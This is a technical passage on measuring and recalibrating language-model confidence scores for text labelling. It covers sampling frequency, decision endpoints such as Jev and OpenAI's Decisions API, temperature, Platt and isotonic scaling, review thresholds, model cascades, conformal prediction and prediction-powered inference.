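The weighting also needs log-probabilities. It can help when they are available but the label's own probability is uninformative. Without them, the user can approximate the weighted value by asking the model several times and averaging its answers. If five runs give 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90 for one text and 90, 80, 90, 70 and 90 for another, the averages are 92 and 84.

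It also helps to ask the model for a probability for every label, as Wang and Li did. The user can then compute a margin or an entropy and check whether the probabilities add up to 100%.

### Counting repeated answers

The sampled frequency of a label, meaning the share of repeated runs in which the model gives it, can be used as its confidence score. With enough runs at temperature 1, this frequency approaches the label's probability, averaged over chains of reasoning if the model reasons before answering.

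The difficulty is precision. Let *p* be the chance that one run gives the label. Score each run as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is *p*, and the variance of one run is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The runs are independent, so the variance of their average is this value divided by the number of runs, *n*. The standard error is its square root:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

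With *p* at 0.8 and ten runs, this gives √(0.16 / 10) = 0.13. The observed frequency would be exactly 0.8 only 30% of the time, and all ten runs would agree 11% of the time. Precision improves slowly:

| Runs | Standard error at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 0.05 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 |

The standard error is smaller when *p* is near 1, but the scores rank texts less well. A label with a probability of 0.98 appears in all ten runs 82% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9999 does so 99.9% of the time, so both usually get a score of 1.0. After ten identical answers, a user can be 95% confident only that *p* is above 0.74. Since chat models give most labels a probability close to 1, a small number of runs will leave most texts tied at the top score.

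The most frequent label's share of the runs is biased upward, because chance partly determines which label is most frequent. If a model is evenly split between two labels, the more frequent label's share over ten runs averages 0.62 instead of 0.5. Choosing the label from one set of runs and measuring its frequency in another avoids this bias.

Agreement between runs also depends on the provider's sampling settings. At temperature 0, every run should give the same label, whatever its probability. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so its users measure agreement at a setting they can't control. In the same forum thread about GPT-5.2, a user wrote that some OpenAI models had a fixed top-p of 0.98. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches the limit. If that report is right, a label with a probability of 0.985 would appear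 in every run of a model that answers immediately, because no other label could be drawn.

Sampling also costs more. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, so labelling a million texts with 500-token prompts would cost $1,000 for input. Ten runs per text would cost $10,000, excluding discounts for repeated prompts and the cost of any reasoning the model writes. Most users should therefore sample only a subset, such as the texts with the lowest stated confidence.

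One advantage of sampling over reading label-token probabilities is that the user counts complete answers, so they can group different wordings of the same label and identify refusals.

### Jev and the Decisions API

A user sends a decision endpoint a text, one or more questions and the allowed answers. TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026. OpenAI released its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, as a beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October.

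Hume gives the example of a customer who writes that three payouts have failed. There are two questions about the message: which team should handle it and whether it needs urgent attention. In his invented figures, the payments team gets 0.91 and urgency gets 0.42. A program could route the message automatically and leave the decision about urgency to a separate rule.

Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found the two services very similar in design. They accept the same three kinds of question:

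| Question | Jev | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A probability | The probability that a condition is true |
| Choice | A probability for each option | The selected option, with a confidence value |
| Score | A distribution over ordered levels | A rating on the ordered levels of a rubric |

The Jev column follows Hume's account, in which the service returns a distribution for every question. The Decisions API's answer types come from *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and the confidence value for a choice comes from 杨's Chinese news report on the launch, *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (2026).

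A selected option with one confidence value gives less information than a full distribution. The value may not even be the top label's probability, since a developer could compute confidence from the margin or entropy instead. The Decisions API accepts up to 400 questions per request, so a user who needs a value for every label can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. These probabilities need not sum to one, which can be useful when no label fits. If a weather bulletin is neither positive nor negative, both probabilities can be low, whereas renormalised scores for the two labels would have to sum to one.

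The same approach can recover the spread of a rating. For a scale from 1 to 5, the user asks whether the rating should be at least 2, at least 3, and so on. The mean is then

$$\mu = 1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} P(Y \ge k)$$

For the product review in the running example, the four probabilities would be 1.00, 0.975, 0.675 and 0.075, and the mean would again be 3.73. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each rating. The service answers the questions separately, so its answers may be inconsistent, for example if "at least 4" gets a higher probability than "at least 3".

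Speed and price are the main advantages. 智东西's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the time for some tasks fell from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds. Willison lists prices of 10 cents per million input tokens for OpenAI's service and 4.2 cents for Jev, with no charge for output. A million 500-token requests would cost $50 with OpenAI and $21 with Jev, much less than sampling a large model.

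### What the endpoints' probabilities mean

According to Hume's account of TypeSafe's proposition, Jev keeps the knowledge of a pretrained language model but reads decision probabilities directly from the model's internal representations, and TypeSafe trains those probabilities against outcomes. This suggests that Jev does not get its probabilities by renormalising label log-probabilities.

TypeSafe has not published the research behind Jev, so Hume tried to infer the design from 10,000 calls to the service. The tests included varying the text length and question order and measuring response time. Hume concluded that Jev probably processes the text once, handles each question in a separate branch and uses a small function, called a readout, to turn each branch's final representation into probabilities. Hume considers the shared processing and direct probabilities well supported, but is least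 certain that the model is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Raschka calls his own explanation of Jev an educated guess.

If Hume is right about the readout, users can't spot a misunderstood question by looking for probability outside the allowed options, because a readout spreads all its probability over those options. A readout also doesn't depend on how common a label's name is as a next word, although the model could still favour some names or positions for other reasons, as the option-order tests in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* suggest.

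Nikunj Handa, who leads OpenAI's API products, said that the team changed how the existing Luna model runs instead of training a new decision model, according to 智东西. The Decisions API's numbers could therefore plausibly come from renormalised token probabilities, but his statement doesn't confirm this.

The returned values may also be rounded. Willison asked the Decisions API whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. In theory, a softmax never produces exactly zero, so either the service or the software displaying the result probably dropped some digits. Rounding is harmless for one obvious picture, but across thousands of texts it could create ties, where many texts get the same score, as stated confidence does.

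### How far to trust an endpoint's confidence

TypeSafe says it trains Jev's probabilities against outcomes, which is a reason to hope they are calibrated. But this could mean cross-entropy training, which favours calibrated probabilities, or training with rewards for correct choices, which favours extreme ones. Even with the right loss, probabilities that are calibrated on the training tasks may not be calibrated on a new one.

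OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) promotes the service as fast, focused and cheap, none of which implies that its probabilities are calibrated. Handa said OpenAI might later train a model specifically for such tasks, which suggests the current service still uses Luna with its original training. If so, its probabilities could be overconfident in the same way as other chat models' label probabilities.

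*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* quotes a manager at Box, an early customer that stores business documents, who says the company uses confidence scores to automate routine work and send lower-confidence cases to reviewers. On 30 insurance certificates, Box found that the Decisions API chose the next step about five times faster than OpenAI's ordinary interface, with the same accuracy. If the true accuracy were 90%, the standard error on 30 cases would be 5.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the low-confidence cases were the ones most likely to be wrong.

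Independent tests have mostly measured accuracy. The research firm AIMultiple ranked Jev seventh and the Decisions API fourteenth in an index based on scores on a range of tasks. That is a reason to take Jev seriously as a classifier. Raschka first thought he could easily build something similar, but wrote that Jev worked better than he had expected. He still doubts that it would beat a classifier trained for one narrow, well-defined problem.

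The clearest outside evidence about confidence is less favourable. On Ibrahim and Zaki's empathy task, Jev's most confident answers were barely more accurate than the base rate. This shows that a specialised endpoint can return a confidence of 0.9 when it has almost no useful information about the answer. It doesn't show that Jev's confidence is poor on easier tasks, because Jev may have been unable to do this one.

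An endpoint's probabilities therefore need the same checks as any other score. A few hundred labelled texts from the user's own task are enough to compare confidence with accuracy and to see whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than correct ones. If the ranking is good but the values are too high, the user can often correct them by fitting a temperature.

For short labels and simple categories, a model that returns log-probabilities with reasoning off is often the easier choice. GPT-6 Luna costs the same per input token through OpenAI's ordinary interface as through the Decisions API, and with the ordinary interface the user can inspect the label mass and the other probable tokens. The Decisions API is better when response time matters or when each text needs many separate questions. Its users should keep their labelled texts and rerun them whenever the provider updates the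 model, because a threshold that works for the current version of Luna may not suit a version trained specifically for decisions.

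## How can the score be recalibrated and used for decisions?

With some labelled texts, a user can often turn an overconfident score into a fairly accurate probability without changing the model. The user compares the scores with how often the labels were right, fits a simple function to the difference, and applies it to new scores. The corrected scores can help the user decide which labels to check, list the plausible labels, or improve statistics about a whole collection of texts.

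### Three corrections

Temperature scaling divides every label's log-probability by a number *T* and renormalises:

$$\hat{p}_T(\ell) = \frac{\hat{p}(\ell)^{1/T}}{\sum_{k \in L} \hat{p}(k)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and then divides by the sum of the roots. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have square roots of 0.975 and 0.224, which become 0.81 and 0.19 after the division. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. To fit the temperature, *T*, the user tries many values on the labelled texts and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss.

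Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, because the largest probability is still the largest after this step. With two labels, it also keeps the texts in the same order of confidence, since it divides every text's log-odds by the same number. With three or more labels, the order can change:

| Text | Probabilities at *T* = 1 | Probabilities at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 |
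| Second | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.07 |

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to keep the confidence ranking of texts only when there are two labels, although *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes it as keeping the ranking. With more labels, a text with two sizeable rival labels can start with a higher top label probability than another text but end with a lower one, because the probabilities of both rivals grow. AUROC can therefore rise or fall, so it needs to be measured again after scaling.

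Platt scaling adds a shift. It takes a confidence *c* and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b)}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for two labels, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the shift *b* set to zero. The shift matters when a model is wrong more often than right on some texts, because a negative shift can push the top label's probability below 0.5 and no temperature can. If the user applies Platt scaling to the probability of one fixed label, such as "spam", the shift can also change the predicted label, much as dividing by a label prior does. Vector scaling, a related method, gives each label its own slope and shift.

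Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It sorts the labelled texts by confidence and merges neighbours whenever the less confident ones have the higher accuracy. Suppose six texts have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, and only the first and third labels are wrong. The second label is right and the third is wrong, so the method merges those two texts and gives both a corrected score of 0.5. The first text gets 0 and the last three get 1. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but it creates ties, and here it assigns complete certainty based on only three correct labels.

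### Which correction to use

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared these methods on Laya, a decision model with downloadable weights. They used 1,065 synthetic texts labeled by a language model, and scored each text with a correction fitted on other texts. They calculated ECE separately for four groups of questions, which differed in type and number of options, and averaged the results.

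| Correction | ECE, all texts together | ECE, average of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| One temperature for everything | 0.173 | 0.205 |
| One temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression per group | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Platt scaling per group | 0.036 | 0.046 |

(For the corrected scores, the first column comes from one random split of the data and the second from ten.)

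The original ECE of 0.073 looked acceptable only because two errors partly cancelled. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. The first group needed a temperature of 4.20 and the second 0.75, so a shared value of 2.43 suited neither. This is a reason to fit a separate temperature for each label set.

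Other studies also find a single temperature too rigid. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, corrected the probabilities of final answers to mathematics questions. Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and dataset when they averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and in 14 when they used the geometric mean. For code revision, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression gave similar results. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) also found no difference between Platt scaling and isotonic regression, each of which cut ECE from 0.023 to 0.007 on Jev's judgements about police crash reports.

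Extreme scores need care with any recalibration method. Khan and Misri had probabilities rounded to four decimals, and almost every 12-option question had at least one option with a probability of exactly zero. Zero has no logarithm, so they replaced each zero with a tiny number. The fitted temperature for the group ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on that number, although the ECE after correction hardly changed. This is another reason to store the original log-probabilities.

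### How many labels a fit needs

With temperature scaling, ten labelled texts per group lowered Laya's average ECE to 0.089, and 320 lowered it only to 0.078. Platt scaling was better with 40 or more texts per group. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found a similar plateau. One temperature fitted on 50 labels lowered Jev's median ECE from 0.092 to 0.059, compared with 0.058 when fitted on 400 labels.

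Ten labels can also make matters worse. Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, calibrated a fine-tuned Llama 2 model for Amazon on 12 yes-or-no product classification tasks. With randomly chosen labels, the average calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE, was:

| Labels per task | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.070 | 0.070 |
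| 10 | 0.103 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

The original error was only half as large as Laya's, so recalibration had less to correct and the noise from fitting to few examples did more harm. Choosing texts to label by favouring those whose scores seemed most in need of correction lowered the best result from 0.042 to 0.038.

The number of mistakes in the sample probably matters more than its size. If a model is 95% accurate, 50 random texts contain only two or three errors that can show how confident it is when wrong. Ma and colleagues found that harder datasets needed fewer labels for this reason. About 50 labels seems a sensible minimum for fitting a temperature, and a few hundred for isotonic regression or a very accurate model.

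### When the data shift

A correction fitted on one kind of text can fail on another. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama 3.1 8B on an easy set of mathematics problems and applied it to a hard set, where it lowered ECE by 0.209. A correction fitted on the hard set raised ECE on the easy set by 0.189, because it was based on many errors and lowered confidence far too much. Using a correction on a different model was riskier still, as one fitted to a Qwen model on the easy set raised Llama's ECE on the same questions by 0.458.

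Temperature scaling works less well on new datasets than tests with random splits suggest. When Khan and Misri left out a whole dataset instead of random texts, the average ECE after temperature scaling was 0.099 instead of 0.073. Across 33 versions of Laya, temperature scaling reduced ECE for 31 with random splits but for only 21 with whole datasets left out.

### Calibration with few or no new labels

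Labelled examples in a prompt can serve as a small calibration set. Before a model reads the fifth example's label, its probabilities for that label are a prediction made after four examples. Dhar and colleagues use these predictions in CalibFormer, a small network with 0.61 million parameters. For each example, the network receives the model's two highest label probabilities, along with measures of how well the model did on the previous example. From these inputs, it estimates the chance that the model's label for the new text is correct. A search then finds the temperature that gives the top label this probability.

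They trained CalibFormer once, on three language models and ten tasks, and tested it on other models and tasks. With randomly chosen examples, the average ECE was:

| Model | Original | Temperature fitted on the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

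CalibFormer had the lowest average for every model, but an ordinary temperature fitted on the same few examples achieved 55% to 90% of the improvement. That may be enough for someone who doesn't want to run another network. The table shows the better of two ways to fit the temperature. CalibFormer sometimes made calibration slightly worse when the model was already well calibrated. On one product-review task, it raised Qwen's ECE from 0.049 to 0.054.

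Kong and colleagues recalibrate a chat model without labels, using only unlabelled texts and a better-calibrated second model, the chat model's own base version. They look for contradictions between the two models' probabilities. Suppose the chat model gives an event a probability of 0.10 in half the cases and 0.70 in the rest, an average of 0.40, while a calibrated reference model always gives 0.50. The event must then happen in half the cases, so the chat model's probabilities are too low by 0.10 on average. The smallest change that removes the contradiction raises them to 0.20 and 0.80.

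This change is certain to help if the reference really is calibrated. With *p* as the original probability and *y* as the outcome, the Brier score falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p - y)^2 - (p + 0.1 - y)^2\right] = 0.2\,(0.5 - 0.4) - 0.01 = 0.01$$

whichever of the events happen. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee, with a weaker form for a reference that is only roughly calibrated. Once they have fitted the correction, new texts need only the chat model.

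They tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using renormalised label probabilities. The results for two of the sets were:

| Model | Questions | ECE, chat model | ECE, base model | ECE, corrected without labels | ECE, temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
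| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.021 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Ministral 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The method without labels did better than the temperature fitted with labels in three of these six cases. It was much weaker for Llama, even though Llama's base model was well calibrated. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the base model's frequent low confidence, which makes it an uninformative reference. The method also requires a base model that the user can run, which excludes most commercial models.

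Using labels from other tasks is simpler but less effective. When Hovsepian and colleagues fitted a temperature on similar product categories, the average error fell only from 0.070 to 0.068, though it varied less between tasks.

### Setting a threshold from costs

The most common use of a confidence score is to accept some labels and send the other texts to a person. Suppose a wrong label costs *C*ₑ and a review costs *C*ᵣ, and that the reviewer is always right. Accepting a label with a calibrated confidence of *p* costs (1 − *p*)*C*ₑ on average, so accepting is cheaper when

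$$p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error costs $10 (*C*ₑ) and a review costs $0.50 (*C*ᵣ), the threshold for accepting a label without review is 0.95. If the reviewer has an error rate of *e*, the threshold drops to 1 − *e* − *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ, which is 0.93 for a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time. Each predicted label needs its own threshold if some mistakes are worse than others. For example, missing a threat is usually worse than flagging a joke.

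Many organisations instead set a target accuracy for all accepted labels, which can lead them to accept labels that would be cheaper to review. Suppose 50 texts have labels that are 99% accurate and the next ten have labels that are 75% accurate. Accepting all 60 meets a 95% target, but each of the last ten labels has an expected error cost of $2.50, five times the price of a review.

A target accuracy has the advantage of not needing calibrated scores. The user can sort labelled texts by raw confidence and find the cutoff that meets the target. Islam used this method to estimate that 58% to 60% of the banking messages could skip human review at a target accuracy of 95%.

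Separate cutoffs can also do much of the work of recalibration. Khan and Misri aimed for an error rate of 10% on the questions Laya answered:

| Scores and cutoffs | Questions answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, one cutoff | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Recalibrated scores, one cutoff | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| Original scores, one cutoff per group | 45.4% | 10.3% |

### Passing difficult texts to a larger model

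A cascade applies the same idea with a larger model as the reviewer. A cheap model labels every text, and the larger, more expensive model relabels only those with low confidence scores. The cost formula still applies, but *e* should be the larger model's error rate on those difficult texts, which is probably higher than its overall rate.

Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues (2024) tested a chain of Llama 3.1 8B, Flan-UL2 and GPT-4o in *LLM Chain Ensembles for Scalable and Accurate Data Annotation*. They measured confidence as the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two labels. The first model kept the third of the texts it was most confident about, the second kept half of the rest, and GPT-4o labelled the last third. When more than one model labelled a text, the final label came from the model whose confidence ranked highest among its own scores. Using ranks avoids directly comparing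 the scores of models with different calibration.

| Task | F1, texts forwarded at random | F1, best single model | F1, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on an issue | 73.9 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| Political ideology | 60.3 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| Misinformation | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.9 |

The advantage over random forwarding shows that log-probabilities helped find the texts that needed another model. On the stance task, F1 was 86.6 for the texts that stopped at the first model and 65.3 for those that reached the third. A chain with two weaker models scored 72.4 on stance, below GPT-4o alone, so a cascade can lose accuracy if its early models are poor.

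Most of the 90-fold saving that Farr and colleagues report comes from shorter answers. They compared $516 for labelling ten million texts with the chain to about $46,000 for having GPT-4o reason step by step on every text. GPT-4o would cost about $1,550 if it gave one-word answers to every text, so the chain itself cuts the cost by a factor of three, before counting the cost of running the other two models.

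Hovsepian and colleagues measured what calibration adds to a cascade. They used the fine-tuned Llama 2 model first, then Flan-UL2 and Claude Instant. A lookup table, learned from labelled texts, decided from the confidence scores whether to stop or call the next model. Claude Instant returned no log-probabilities, so Llama scored its answers. The table gives F1 and cost relative to Llama alone:

| Policy | F1 | Cost |
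|---|---|---|
| All three models vote, calibrated scores | 1.046 | 7.0 |
| Cascade, original scores | 1.016 | 1.9 |
| Cascade, calibrated scores | 1.058 | 3.2 |

The calibrated cascade was the most accurate and cost less than half as much as the vote. It called the expensive models more often than the uncalibrated cascade did, so the extra accuracy added to the cost. These are the best results from several settings, so a user who has to pick one in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

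### Listing the plausible labels

Instead of accepting or rejecting one label, a user can ask for a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction provides such sets without assuming that the scores are calibrated. It takes *n* labelled texts and computes for each one how badly the model did:

$$s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(\text{correct label of text } i)$$

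To miss the correct label at most a share *α* of the time, the user sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the value at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new text contains every label whose value of 1 − *p̂* is no higher than that. With 99 labelled texts and *α* at 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th value is 0.85, the set contains all labels with a probability of at least 0.15. For the product review with probabilities of 0.60 for a rating of 4, 0.30 for 3, 0.075 for 5 and 0.025 for 2, the set is {3, 4}.

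The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled texts and the new text is equally probable. The new text's value is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the *k* lowest with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. A random sample from the texts to be classified meets this requirement, but last year's texts, or texts chosen because they looked difficult, may not. The user also has to fit any temperature on a separate sample, because a temperature tuned to the labelled texts would treat them differently from the new one.

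The 90% is an average over all texts. If 5% of comments are hateful, the sets could miss the correct label for half of the hateful comments and still reach 90% overall by covering 92.1% of the others. Using a separate cutoff for each label fixes this but requires enough examples of every label.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but the sets become large. In Islam's test, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly zero for 6.2% of messages. A 95% guarantee would therefore probably need sets containing all 77 intents, because the cutoff would have to include labels with zero probability. A 90% guarantee could still give useful sets.

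### Statistics from machine-labelled texts

Researchers often want a number about a whole corpus, such as the share of hateful comments, and don't need every label to be right. Averaging the model's labels or probabilities gives a biased answer if its errors don't cancel out. Researchers can estimate that bias from a small random sample labeled by people, then subtract it. Suppose a model's average probability for "hateful" is 0.14 over 10,000 comments. On a random 500 of them, its average is 0.15, but people label only 10% as hateful. The model's average is too high by 0.05 on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the comments is 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09.

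Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its general form, it replaces the missing human label of text *i* with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's prediction, *Y*ᵢ is the human label, *S*ᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the text is chosen for labelling. The average of *S*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ over possible samples is 1, so the average of the whole expression is *Y*ᵢ, however bad the model is. A better model makes the estimate more precise because the differences *Y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ vary less. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for these differences and 0.3 for the human labels, 500 human labels used with the model give about the same precision as 500 × (0.3/0.2)² = 1,125 without it.

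Wang and Li used this estimator to test whether *g*ᵢ should be a probability or a 0 or 1 based on the model's top label. They estimated regression coefficients on three datasets with three models. One coefficient, for example, was the difference in the share of opinion sentences between left-wing and centrist news outlets. Probabilities did better in only five of the nine comparisons without human correction, but in all nine with it, where they lowered the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. In a second version, they first fitted a regression to predict the human labels from the model's output, and the gain from probabilities shrank to between 0.6% and 4.1%.

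The table below shows the errors for two of the datasets, in percentage points. Each cell gives the error with probabilities, then the error with top labels.

| Data and model | No correction | Direct correction | Learned correction | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.62 / 4.86 | 5.78 / 5.99 | 4.81 / 4.86 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.16 / 5.51 | 4.84 / 5.67 | 4.66 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
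| Hate speech, Qwen3-32B | 3.84 / 3.26 | 5.62 / 6.25 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Protest events, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80 / 3.98 | 4.40 / 5.21 | 4.12 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protest events, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.46 / 3.47 | 4.38 / 5.34 | 4.09 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protest events, Qwen3-32B | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 | 5.19 |

On hate speech, direct correction with Luna's or Qwen's probabilities did worse than using only the human labels, while the learned correction always did better. Leaving the probabilities uncorrected gave a lower error than either correction in five of the six rows. These models happened to have little bias on these questions, but a researcher couldn't know that without human labels. On the third dataset, of news sentences, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.80, compared with 12.35 for human labels alone. Correction mainly protects against an unknown bias.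 It also gives valid error margins, since nominal 95% intervals under the learned correction contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

Label log-probabilities can be used in the same formula as these stated probabilities, but when they are extreme, they may add little information beyond the top label. Recalibrating them first might help.

Confidence can also be used to choose which texts people label. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, predict the model's squared error on each text from its stated confidence and make *π*ᵢ proportional to the square root of that prediction. A person is then three times as likely to label a text with an expected squared error of 0.09 as one with 0.01. Dividing by *π*ᵢ keeps the estimate unbiased. They also multiply the model's predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen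 to minimise the estimate's error, so a useless model gets a weight near zero and doesn't make the estimate worse. In studies of politeness, stance and political bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%.

### Checking the score before and after use

Whatever the use, the user needs evidence from texts that played no part in the fit. A workable procedure has five steps:

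1. Draw a random sample of the texts to be classified, say 400, and have people label them without seeing the model's answers. Fit the correction on half and test it on the other half. If one document supplies several judgements, keep them in the same half, as *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* does, or the test will look too good.

2. Draw a reliability plot. Sort the test texts into groups by confidence and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. With 40 texts per group and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so small gaps mean little. ECE has the same problem. Khan and Misri calculated that even perfectly calibrated scores could have an ECE of almost 0.20 in a group of 25 texts.

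3. Repeat the comparison for each predicted label, language and type of text, keeping the sign of the gap so that opposite errors don't cancel. Among Laya's questions with three to five options, confidence was 22 points too low for Japanese texts and 15 points too high for Arabic ones.

4. Apply the planned threshold to the test texts and count how many labels it accepts and how many of those are wrong. Sixty accepted labels with no errors are enough to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

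5. Label a fresh sample after any change to the model, the prompt, the label names or the output format, and at intervals even if nothing has changed, since the incoming texts may have. Fixing the model version, where the provider allows it, prevents changes that nobody notices.
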